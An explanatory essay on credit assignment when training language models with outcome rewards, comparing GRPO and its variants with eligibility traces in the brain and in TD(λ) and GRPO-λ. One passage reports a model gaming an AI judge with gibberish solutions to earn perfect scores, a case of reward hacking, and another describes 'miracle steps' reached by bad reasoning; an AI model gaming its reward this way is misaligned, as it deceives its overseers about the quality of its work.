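# Sparse credit assignment and the coherence of long reasoning chains

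## Rewards, reasoning steps and the question of credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions produced a result. A chess player who loses after sixty moves faces it, and so does any learning system that acts many times before it gets feedback. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, the assignment of credit determines which actions the program takes more often.

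Credit assignment has become a pressing problem for large language models. Developers teach these models to reason by having them write out long solutions, checking the final answers and rewarding the right ones. A solution may run to thousands of words, but the reward is a single number. One proposal is to apply the reward only to the few steps that decided the result. Most of the text would then get no correction, and it is not obvious that the reasoning would stay coherent.

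### How a model writes, and how a reward changes it

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only after the last token. A *step* is a single move in the chain, such as a deduction or a calculation, and spans many tokens. According to Zhang, a typical chain has about 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

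In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer, and is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For mathematics, the check may just compare the answer with a known one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests and theorem provers among the possible checkers for code and formal proofs.

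The reward acts on the model through a *policy gradient* ("policy" is the field's word for the probabilities with which a system chooses its actions). Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. Training shifts the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient in each term is the change to the parameters that would make the token just written more likely in the same context. The factor $A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage is the only part of the expression that can depend on whether the token made sense, so the way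 it is calculated matters a great deal.

### One number for every token

The most common source is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, the checker returns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

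Every token of answer $i$ then receives the same $A_i$.

Suppose the question is "If 3x + 1 = 16, what is the absolute value of x?" and the model writes four answers, of which only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If the correct answer is 300 tokens long, each token gets +1.73.

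Suppose the model mistakenly wrote x = −5 instead of x = 5 in the first answer. The checker tested only the absolute value, which is 5 either way. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list this kind of harmless error in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* as one of six ways a model they studied reached right answers through bad reasoning. (Another was cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct.) The tokens containing the error get +1.73 like all the others, and the update makes the same error more likely. If the second answer correctly worked out x = 5 but then reported 15, the tokens of its correct algebra get −0.58.

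The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling it "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the solution, and the update reinforces those too.

The complaint is fair about any single update, but over many samples, a step becomes more likely only if answers containing it are correct more often than answers in which the model wrote something else at that point. An error that usually ruins the answer therefore becomes less likely, even though it occasionally receives +1.73. The sign slip, however, has no effect on the absolute value, so the average change to its probability is close to zero, and outcome training has no steady tendency to remove it.

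Many groups contribute nothing to training because their answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is zero in both cases. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. The variant DAPO discards them. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the example to +0.75 and −0.25. Both variants still give every token in an answer the same advantage.

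### Sparse reward is not sparse credit

Dividing credit more finely requires an estimate of how the chance of success changed over the chain. The *value* of a point in the chain is the expected reward from there onward. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from that point.

Suppose a correct chain of four steps starts with a value of 0.25, and the values after each step are 0.30, 0.20, 0.90 and 1.00. The steps changed the chance of success by +0.05, −0.10, +0.70 and +0.10. The second step was harmful, and the third was a *decisive step*, one that changes the chance of success by a large amount. The four changes add up to 0.75, which is the final reward minus the starting value and also the numerator of the GRPO advantage for the correct answer in the earlier example. GRPO in effect credits each of the four steps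 with the full 0.75, including the harmful one.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace this coarseness to the basic policy gradient, which credits every action with the same scalar. The standard first fix is to exclude rewards that came before an action from that action's weight, but this changes nothing here because the only reward comes at the end. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network because it uses a lot of memory and because accurate estimates at every token are hard to learn when only the last token gets a score.

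A *sparse reward* arrives rarely, for example once per chain, while *sparse credit* is an update that strengthens or weakens only a few chosen steps or tokens. Ordinary GRPO combines a very sparse reward with very dense credit, because it applies the same advantage to every token in the chain. To make the credit sparse as well, a developer would keep the single reward and set the advantage to zero everywhere except, say, on the tokens of the third step in a four-step chain. The other three steps would then be *unscored steps*, with no reward or credit of their own. Brains and older learning algorithms have another way of connecting a late reward to earlier activity, a fading record known as an *eligibility trace*.

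The reward can also be made less sparse. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* goes to an individual reasoning step. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable as long as the checker is but don't directly show which steps helped, while process rewards are more detailed but come from learned models, which can be biased or exploited. Karpathy gave the example of a model that earned perfect marks from an AI judge with solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". DeepSeek gave a similar reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for not using learned reward models in its reasoning training.

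People also use entropy and KL divergence to study what training did to a chain. *Entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If two tokens have a probability of one half each, the entropy is one bit; if one of them has 99%, it is about 0.08 bits. Where entropy is high, the chain could easily have gone another way. *KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

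Developers use a *KL penalty*, based on KL divergence, to keep a model close to a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The penalty lowers the training objective as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the reference. It can constrain unscored reasoning steps because it can apply to every token, whether or not the token earned any credit. Developers have weakened this constraint in practice. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where the developers also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

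### Four things a chain can get right

Whether a chain stays good under such training depends on the criteria used to judge it. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found the field's terminology badly muddled and proposed clearer criteria. Three of the four properties that matter here closely follow theirs.

A step is *coherent* if the question or earlier steps supply its premises. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent because nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. A step is *valid* if it is correct. Validity is usually the stricter requirement. If the question does supply the 42, a step that adds it to 16 and gets 68 is coherent but wrong. However, a step can also be valid without being coherent. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that if someone deletes a step from a correct derivation, the next step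 loses its stated premise but may still follow from the remaining text.

*Usefulness* is how much a step contributes to reaching the correct answer, and one way to measure it is by the change in value. An outcome reward directly tracks only this one of the four properties, and usefulness is a poor guide to the other three. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the ProcessBench benchmark, on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers to olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues describe an extreme case, "miracle steps", in which the right result suddenly appears after some confused work, with no derivation. Such a step is extremely useful, but it is incoherent in the same way as the unexplained 42.

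The fourth property, *legibility*, is whether a human reader can follow the text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training constrained only the format of its reasoning, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. Such a chain can still be valid, even if it is hard to read. For the later model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance to make the text readable.

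### Two expectations about the steps without credit

One might expect unscored steps to stay sound because pretraining on huge amounts of text made orderly arguments probable before reinforcement learning began, and because sound premises make right answers more likely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a correct chain ends in a correct answer, $\beta$ the same probability for a flawed chain, and $p$ the share of chains that are correct. For large groups, the average GRPO advantage is

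$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for correct chains, and} \ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for flawed ones,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.4$, these come to about +0.84 and −0.56. A flawed chain that happens to hit the right answer still gets +1.04, but there are too few of those to reverse the trend.

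The result assumes that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, which is reasonable for most problems but not guaranteed for each one. If the model can produce the answer without the reasoning, the gap narrows, and at $\alpha = \beta$ the pressure on the reasoning disappears. Mang and colleagues had a model answer competition problems with no reasoning at all. The correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps.

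Wen and colleagues also assume that the advantage reaches the whole chain, which is not the case when credit is sparse. If most steps get an advantage of zero, the theorem does not directly cover them, and the first expectation must rely much more on pretraining.

The rival expectation is that such steps will drift because nothing corrects them. There are already signs of drift under outcome rewards, where every step gets at least a share of the common credit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models could solve many test tasks without written reasoning, so accuracy could rise without training shaping the chain. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift away from ordinary language, but not that it causes this drift. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026)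 measures drift directly in a model that reasons about what an image shows and then draws a box around the right object. After 500 updates that rewarded only the position of the box, the share of correct boxes with the wrong object category rose from 6.54% to 7.94%. The increase is small, but too large to attribute to chance in a test of 10,000 samples.

Both expectations oversimplify by assuming that training leaves unscored steps unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that training in practice updates parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty. The steps of a single chain also share those parameters, so an update aimed at one step can change another for better or worse, an effect known as *gradient coupling*.

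## Eligibility traces in the brain and in reinforcement learning

*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) uses the example of an animal in a T-shaped maze to explain why delayed reward is a problem for the brain. The animal turns left at the junction and finds cheese some seconds later. At the junction, the neurons that represent its position and those that start the left turn are active together, but their signals last only milliseconds, and the neurons may have fallen silent by the time the animal finds the cheese. A rule that changed only the currently active connections would then leave the connections involved in the turn unchanged.

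One solution is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark on the connections that were active at the junction. A later reward can turn this mark into a lasting change. Reinforcement learning has an algorithm of the same name that works in much the same way, and both give the most credit to the most recent events.

### The three-factor rule

A synapse is the connection through which one neuron influences another, and its weight is the strength of that influence. In the classical account, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, joint activity of the sending and the receiving neuron is enough to change the weight. Nothing in that account depends on whether the behaviour was any good. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the extended version as two equations:

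$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(x)\, g(y) - \frac{e}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e \cdot M(t).$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is the state of the receiving one, $f$ and $g$ convert these into numbers, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Their product raises the trace $e$, which then fades with time constant $\tau$. The trace does not change the weight $w$ until the third factor $M$ arrives. $M$ is usually a neuromodulator such as dopamine, a chemical that a small group of neurons releases over large parts of the brain. In reward learning, $M$ represents the reward minus the expected reward, so it has the same role as the advantage in a policy gradient. When the reward is lower than expected, $M$ is negative and the synapses marked by a trace weaken.

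With a time constant of one second, 37% of the trace is left after one second and less than 2% after four.

Dopamine reaches many synapses at once, but only the marked ones change, so a single broadcast signal produces sparse credit. Some marked synapses had nothing to do with the reward. Gerstner and colleagues point out that over many trials, only the synapses whose activity correlates with reward consistently grow stronger. Outcome training of language models relies on the same kind of averaging.

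Theorists expected eligibility traces for simple actions to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, years before anyone had measured one in a mammal. Gerstner and colleagues explain this range with the example of a baby who grasps a bottle of milk at the third attempt, with each attempt taking about a second. The milk would come too late to strengthen anything if the trace faded in much less than a second, while a much longer trace would strengthen the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one.

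### Experiments on synapses

Yagishita and colleagues, whose work Gerstner and colleagues review, ran the most direct test. They studied neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. They released the transmitter glutamate at a single synapse, made the receiving neuron fire three times immediately afterwards, and repeated this pairing ten times within a second. They then used light to make dopamine fibres fire for about 0.3 seconds, varying the delay. After 15 trials, they measured the spine, the small bump on the neuron that carries the synapse and grows as the synapse strengthens. The spine grew most when dopamine arrived during the pairing, and growth was still visible when dopamine arrived one second later.

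Experiments in slices of cortex and hippocampus found traces with other durations.

| Region | Third factor | Delay that worked | Delay that failed | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | Up to 1 s | 4 s | Stronger |
| Cortex | Noradrenaline | Up to 5 s | 10 s | Stronger |
| Cortex | Serotonin | Up to 2.5 s | 5 s | Weaker |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | Up to about 1 min | 10 min or more | Stronger instead of weaker |

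Dopamine had no effect in the striatum when it came a second before the pairing began, and neither did noradrenaline or serotonin in the cortex when they came just before the pairing. The equations predict this, since there is no trace yet for the third factor to act on.

The cortical results, from He and colleagues, suggest that the same kind of synapse can hold two separate traces. When the sending neuron fired before the receiving one, the pairing left a trace that noradrenaline converted into a strengthening of the synapse. The reverse order left a shorter-lived trace that serotonin converted into a weakening. A single signed reward signal is therefore only one way a brain could implement credit and blame.

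The hippocampal experiment in the table is weaker evidence for a trace that links actions to rewards. The pairing took about eight minutes and the dopamine stayed in the bath for about ten minutes, so neither resembles a brief event in an animal's life. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the experiment captured part of memory consolidation, in which a synaptic mark lasts about an hour.

### Traces that need only the sending neuron

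Another form of learning in the hippocampus, called behavioural time scale synaptic plasticity, casts doubt on the first equation. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. A neuron can acquire such a spot in a single trial if it produces a plateau potential, a large and prolonged electrical event in its branches. In slice experiments by Bittner and colleagues, synapses grew stronger even when their input had stopped one or two seconds before the plateau, and also when the plateau came first.

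The plateau can take the place of the third factor, but it is less clear whether the receiving neuron helps set the trace. Gerstner and colleagues thought it did, through a mild rise in voltage near the synapse. They predicted that input to a single synapse, which raises the voltage by less than 2 millivolts, would leave no trace.

Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, tested how the receiving neuron's voltage affects plasticity in mice running on a circular treadmill. They injected current to trigger plateaus and shifted the neuron's voltage at the same time. In eight previously silent cells, they raised the voltage by about 10 millivolts, which made the cells fire, but the plateaus still only strengthened inputs. In five place cells, they lowered it by about 15 millivolts, which almost abolished firing around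 the old place field, but the inputs there weakened as usual. In their model, weak synapses strengthen and strong ones weaken, and the trace depends only on the sending neuron. But when they suppressed the voltage much more strongly, the synapses strengthened less. Some local voltage change therefore still seems necessary, though the synapse's own input may normally supply it.

Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, worked out where such a rule leads. They gave each synapse one trace for strengthening and one for weakening, both set by the sending neuron. If $I_p$ and $I_d$ measure how much these two traces overlap in time with the signal from the plateau, the weight settles at

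$$w^* = \frac{I_p}{I_p + I_d}.$$

The weight stays bounded no matter how often the reward signal returns. If the two traces had the same shape, their ratio would be the same at every delay, and timing would not affect the final weight. The model therefore needs a weakening trace that lasts longer than the strengthening one.

The chemistry is also less settled than it looked in 2018. A leading candidate for the trace was CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active for several seconds after a synapse receives input. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, reported a profound learning deficit in neurons from mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling. But Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024), in *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, detected no CaMKII activity during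 the pairing. It appeared 10 to 100 seconds later and spread through the dendritic branch instead of staying at the stimulated synapse. When they blocked the enzyme 30 seconds after the pairing, the synapse strengthened by 14% instead of 89%. They concluded that CaMKII is a late signal that acts on synapses something else has already marked, and not the trace itself.

The same experiments bear on the 2018 prediction. Jain and colleagues stimulated one spine five times, waited 0.75 seconds and injected current into the neuron. The response grew by an average of 90% at that spine and 1% at neighbouring spines, although each input had raised the recorded voltage by only 0.4 to 2 millivolts. A single weak input was apparently enough to produce this change, though the voltage inside the spine may have been higher than the electrode in the cell body showed. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*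 lists whether this kind of learning occurs outside one part of the hippocampus as an open problem.

### Holding a choice in activity, or recalling it

Neurons could also bridge a delay by firing until the outcome is known, rather than by leaving a chemical mark. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) looked for this activity in *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex*, using three rats that chose between two arms of a maze. One arm gave water 72% of the time and the other 12%, and these odds switched between the arms without warning. The rats learned the outcome only after returning to a shared corridor, where for about a second they had no external cue to which arm they had visited.

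Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory, encoded the rats' choice throughout that gap and when the outcome arrived. Only 4% to 8% of the neurons in each subregion encoded it for the whole second. Most did so for part of the time, so the information passed from one set of neurons to another. The recordings show that the information was available when the rats needed it, but not that they learned from it.

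Continuous firing is a poor explanation for learning over longer delays. Animals can learn to avoid a food that makes them ill hours later, even after one experience. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, either made them ill or stimulated the hindbrain neurons that signal illness. They recorded from the central amygdala throughout. The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons there, and nearly all of these became much less active once the mice stopped drinking. The illness signal then selectively reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour. Those that it reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour when the mice tasted it again days later.

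Here the outcome reactivates the representation of its likely cause, and the events of the half hour in between need not share the credit. Familiarity also affects which events get credit. Mice that had safely drunk the same flavour on four earlier days still preferred it to water after the illness.

There may still be a slow trace. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that neurons in the same hindbrain area release acetylcholine into the central amygdala, both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive to glutamate for long enough to be consistent with this kind of learning, and mice learned less well when the researchers reduced its supply. Neurons could fall quiet after the meal but remain easier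 to reactivate than their neighbours, which would reconcile the two studies, though neither proves it.

### The trace as an algorithm

In reinforcement learning the counterpart of the dopamine signal is the *temporal difference error*, or TD error. With $V(s_t)$ as the estimated value of state $s_t$ and $r_t$ as the reward that follows, it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things turn out better than estimated, which can happen well before any reward. When the third step of the earlier four-step chain raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.90, the TD error is +0.70 (with $\gamma = 1$), even though the checker has not yet received an answer.

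The algorithm TD($\lambda$) combines this error with a trace:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta V(s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t.$$

The trace is now a list with one number per parameter. At each step the program multiplies the old trace by $\gamma\lambda$ and adds the gradient of the current value estimate, $\nabla_\theta V(s_t)$, which describes how each parameter affects that estimate. It then changes each parameter by the product of the learning rate $\alpha$, the TD error and that parameter's trace. To train a policy instead of a value estimate, a developer replaces $\nabla_\theta V(s_t)$ with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

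At $\lambda = 0$ the old trace disappears at once, and each error corrects only the latest estimate. This can still solve a delayed reward problem. Gerstner and colleagues explain that information about the reward moves backwards over repeated trials, first to the state before the reward, then to the one before that. They describe longer traces as a convenient way to speed this up. Learning with $\lambda = 0$ works well in a maze, where the animal passes the same junction repeatedly. A long reasoning chain almost never recurs word for word, so the information has to spread between states that the value estimate has learned to treat as similar.

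At $\lambda = 1$, only the discount $\gamma$ shrinks the trace, and if $\gamma = 1$ as well, the trace does not fade. Over a whole episode, the updates at $\lambda = 1$ add up to what the program would get by comparing each estimate with the final outcome.

Unlike a synapse, which does not change without a trace, a reasoning step can still change through gradient coupling after its own contribution to the trace has decayed to zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

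Recent evidence also challenges the match between the algorithm and the brain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed an average of 94 pairings to learn with 60 seconds between trials, and 8.8 with 600 seconds. Total training time was about the same, so the mice learned just as much from about a tenth as many rewards. This relationship held for intervals from 30 to 600 seconds but not for an hour, where mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

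The TD model they tested could not reproduce the pattern. A retrospective model did better. At each reward, it updates its estimate of how often the tone came before the reward, then converts that estimate into a prediction of reward. These experiments tested how much a mouse learns from each reward and did not determine how long a trace lasts. In every group, the reward came little more than a second after the tone, a delay that the striatal trace can roughly span.

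### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the trace the form that became standard in policy gradient training. For each action they add up the TD errors that follow, with fading weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

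The trace keeps a record of each action until later errors occur, whereas this formula assigns later errors back to each action. Both produce the same total update if the parameters stay fixed while the model writes a chain.

The four-step chain from the previous section shows what $\lambda$ does. Its values were 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.90 and 1.00, and the answer was correct. With $\gamma = 1$ the steps get these advantages:

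| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.75 |
| 2 (harmful) | −0.10 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| 3 (decisive) | +0.70 | +0.75 | +0.80 |
| 4 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the second step gets positive credit because it came just before a very good step. At $\lambda = 1$ it gets nearly as much credit as the step that rescued the chain.

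With $\lambda = 1$, the second step's credit is right on average but very noisy in any single chain. The model has a 20% chance of success after that step, so if it continued from there many times, the step would get +0.70 in a fifth of the chains and −0.30 in the rest. The average is −0.10, which is the step's true effect. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives −0.10 from a single chain, but only because the example assumes perfect value estimates. If the estimates are wrong, the credit is wrong in the same direction every time, and more samples do not help. Developers choose $\lambda$ to balance this systematic error against the noise.

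### How far back the credit reaches

If the value estimate is useless and stays flat until the checker returns its verdict, the only TD error occurs at the end, and a token $k$ places earlier gets $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ of it.

At $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$, the weight halves every 69 tokens. After 1,000 tokens it is about 0.00004, and in a long chain the last 100 tokens carry 63% of the total weight. At 0.999, the weight halves every 693 tokens and is still 0.37 after 1,000. But Zhang's figure for hard competition problems was 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, and after 10,000 the weight is below 0.00005. Every token gets the same credit only when $\gamma\lambda$ is exactly 1, and with a flat value estimate that is the pattern GRPO produces.

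A trace that decays quickly thus makes credit sparse without anyone choosing which steps receive it. It gives the most credit to the tokens nearest the end, where a model typically restates a result it has already found.

A good value estimate reduces how far back the trace has to reach. If the estimate jumps from 0.20 to 0.90 as soon as the model has written the decisive step, the large TD error occurs within that step, and the trace has to cover tens of tokens instead of thousands. How much fading matters therefore depends on how soon the estimate rises after progress. Accurate values at every token are hard to learn for language models, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the value network.

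### When the most recent step is not the responsible one

The weights fade on the assumption that recent events are more likely to have caused the outcome. This is a sensible guess for a baby reaching for a bottle, but it fails when something irrelevant happens between the cause and the reward. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, describes tasks in which an animal sees several cues and only one of them matters. In such tasks, a reward signal that acts on whatever was recently active also strengthens the distractors, and it most strengthens those closest to the reward.

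Humans and monkeys do better than this, at least with an intact prefrontal cortex. In experiments that Stolyarova reviews, people tended to repeat whatever choice had immediately preceded a reward, but they also learned which choice had produced it. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, lost the ability to link a reward to the choice that produced it. Instead, they credited choices that were close to the reward in time, or that they had made often while rewards were plentiful.

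Credit assignment in reasoning chains is prone to the same mistake. Suppose a model finds the right substitution at token 2,000, then writes 8,000 tokens of routine algebra. With a flat value estimate and $\gamma\lambda = 0.999$, the substitution gets about 0.0003 of the final error, while the sentence that states the answer gets almost all of it. If the trace faded more slowly, the substitution would get more credit, but so would every false start around it. No single fading rate can credit the substitution without also crediting the 8,000 tokens after it.

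### Choosing what leaves a trace

One reply is to let some steps leave a stronger trace than others. Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Credit Assignment*, treat a family of TD algorithms in which a weight controls how much each update counts. In a simple case, the trace becomes

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \omega_t\, \nabla_\theta V(s_t).$$

If $\omega_t$ is zero, the step leaves no trace and gets no credit from later errors. With $\omega_t = 1$ at the substitution and zero during the algebra, only the substitution would get credit. But the weight does not stop the trace from fading, so the substitution would still get 0.0003.

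To fix that, the fading has to vary as well. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allows $\lambda$ to differ from state to state. With $\gamma = 1$, a developer could set $\lambda$ to 1 at the unselected tokens and 0.99 at the selected ones. A chain with five selected tokens would then pass 96% of the final error back to the first of them ($0.99^4 \approx 0.96$), regardless of how much text lay in between.

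Chelu and colleagues also describe algorithms that assign credit to states the agent did not visit this time but that could have led to the same state. An ordinary trace cannot do this because it records only the states the agent visited. This work leaves open how to choose the weights $\omega_t$. To set them well, a developer must already have some idea of which steps matter, and a decisive step with a weight of zero gets no credit.

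In *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018) let the network learn which earlier steps receive the error signal. They worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. The usual training method sends the error signal back through every update, which takes a lot of computation for long sequences. Their network instead stores past states and, at later points, uses a learned attention mechanism to select a few that seem relevant to the present one and feed them into its current computation. During training, the error signal goes directly back to the selected states, then through a short stretch of the sequence around them.

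Distance no longer matters much in this scheme, since a state from thousands of items ago is one jump away. On tasks with long gaps between a cue and its use, such as copying symbols after a long run of blanks, the method matched or beat training through the full sequence. Ke and colleagues took their inspiration from the way people are reminded of old events, and the amygdala recordings of Zimmerman and colleagues look like a biological case of it: the outcome reactivates one earlier experience, and learning follows there. (RUDDER, another approach to long delays, moves the reward itself to the steps that earned it.)

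The comparison with reasoning has limits. Ke and colleagues trained on tasks with known correct outputs, which provide far more information than a single right-or-wrong verdict. Attention also selects states that are useful to the current computation, which may not be the ones that caused success. A state that the network never recalls gets no error signal through attention, however important it was.

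## Eligibility traces applied to language models

Eligibility traces need an error signal, which TD(λ) computes at every step from a value estimate. GRPO has no value network to provide that estimate. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adds traces to GRPO by using the single advantage it already computes for the whole answer in place of the missing per-step errors. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with S-trace, which gives extra credit to a selected fifth of the tokens.

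Filling in the errors this way looks like a modest approximation, but it reverses which end of the answer gets the most credit.

### The same advantage at every token

Write $g_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the change that makes token $t$ more likely. Parthasarathi and colleagues first regroup the terms of generalized advantage estimation by error instead of by token:

$$\sum_t A_t\, g_t = \sum_t \delta_t\, e_t, \qquad e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + g_t.$$

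This step is exact. Next they replace every $\delta_t$ with $A$, the group advantage of the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the update becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, e_t = A \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j\, g_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{t=j}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-j} = \frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^{T-j+1}}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

Token $j$ receives one share of the advantage for itself and one for every later token, so tokens near the start receive the most. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.98$, an early token in a long answer has a weight of about 50, the tenth from last has a weight of about 9, and the last has a weight of 1.

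With real TD errors and a flat value estimate, the last token gets the most credit instead.

The four-step chain from the earlier sections shows what the replacement loses. Its advantage was 0.75 before division by the standard deviation. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.5$, the steps get this credit:

| Step | With real TD errors | With 0.75 in place of each error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.19 | +1.41 |
| 2 (harmful) | +0.28 | +1.31 |
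| 3 (decisive) | +0.75 | +1.13 |
| 4 | +0.10 | +0.75 |

The harmful step now gets more credit than the decisive one. The real errors add up to 0.75 over the chain, while the replacements add up to 3, because the program counts the same result once per step, which would be 300 times in a 300-token answer.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish decisive tokens from filler. The weights $w_j$ do not change that, because they depend only on a token's position and the length of the answer. Two correct answers of equal length therefore get the same weights wherever their decisive steps are.

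The replacement does remove the distance problem. In the earlier example of a substitution followed by 8,000 tokens of algebra, the substitution now gets nearly the maximum weight, but so does every false start around it. GRPO already had this property, and GRPO-λ becomes GRPO when $\lambda = 0$.

### How the papers describe the weighting

Parthasarathi and colleagues call the ordinary trace "recent" and say its weights decay further back in time. That is true of any single trace $e_t$, in which the newest token counts most, but not of the total update, which adds up all the traces. Mou and colleagues also call these methods "recency-based", but recognise that they reinforce early tokens more. Their formula for a token's total weight in GRPO-λ reduces to the sum above if the model has not changed since it wrote the answer.

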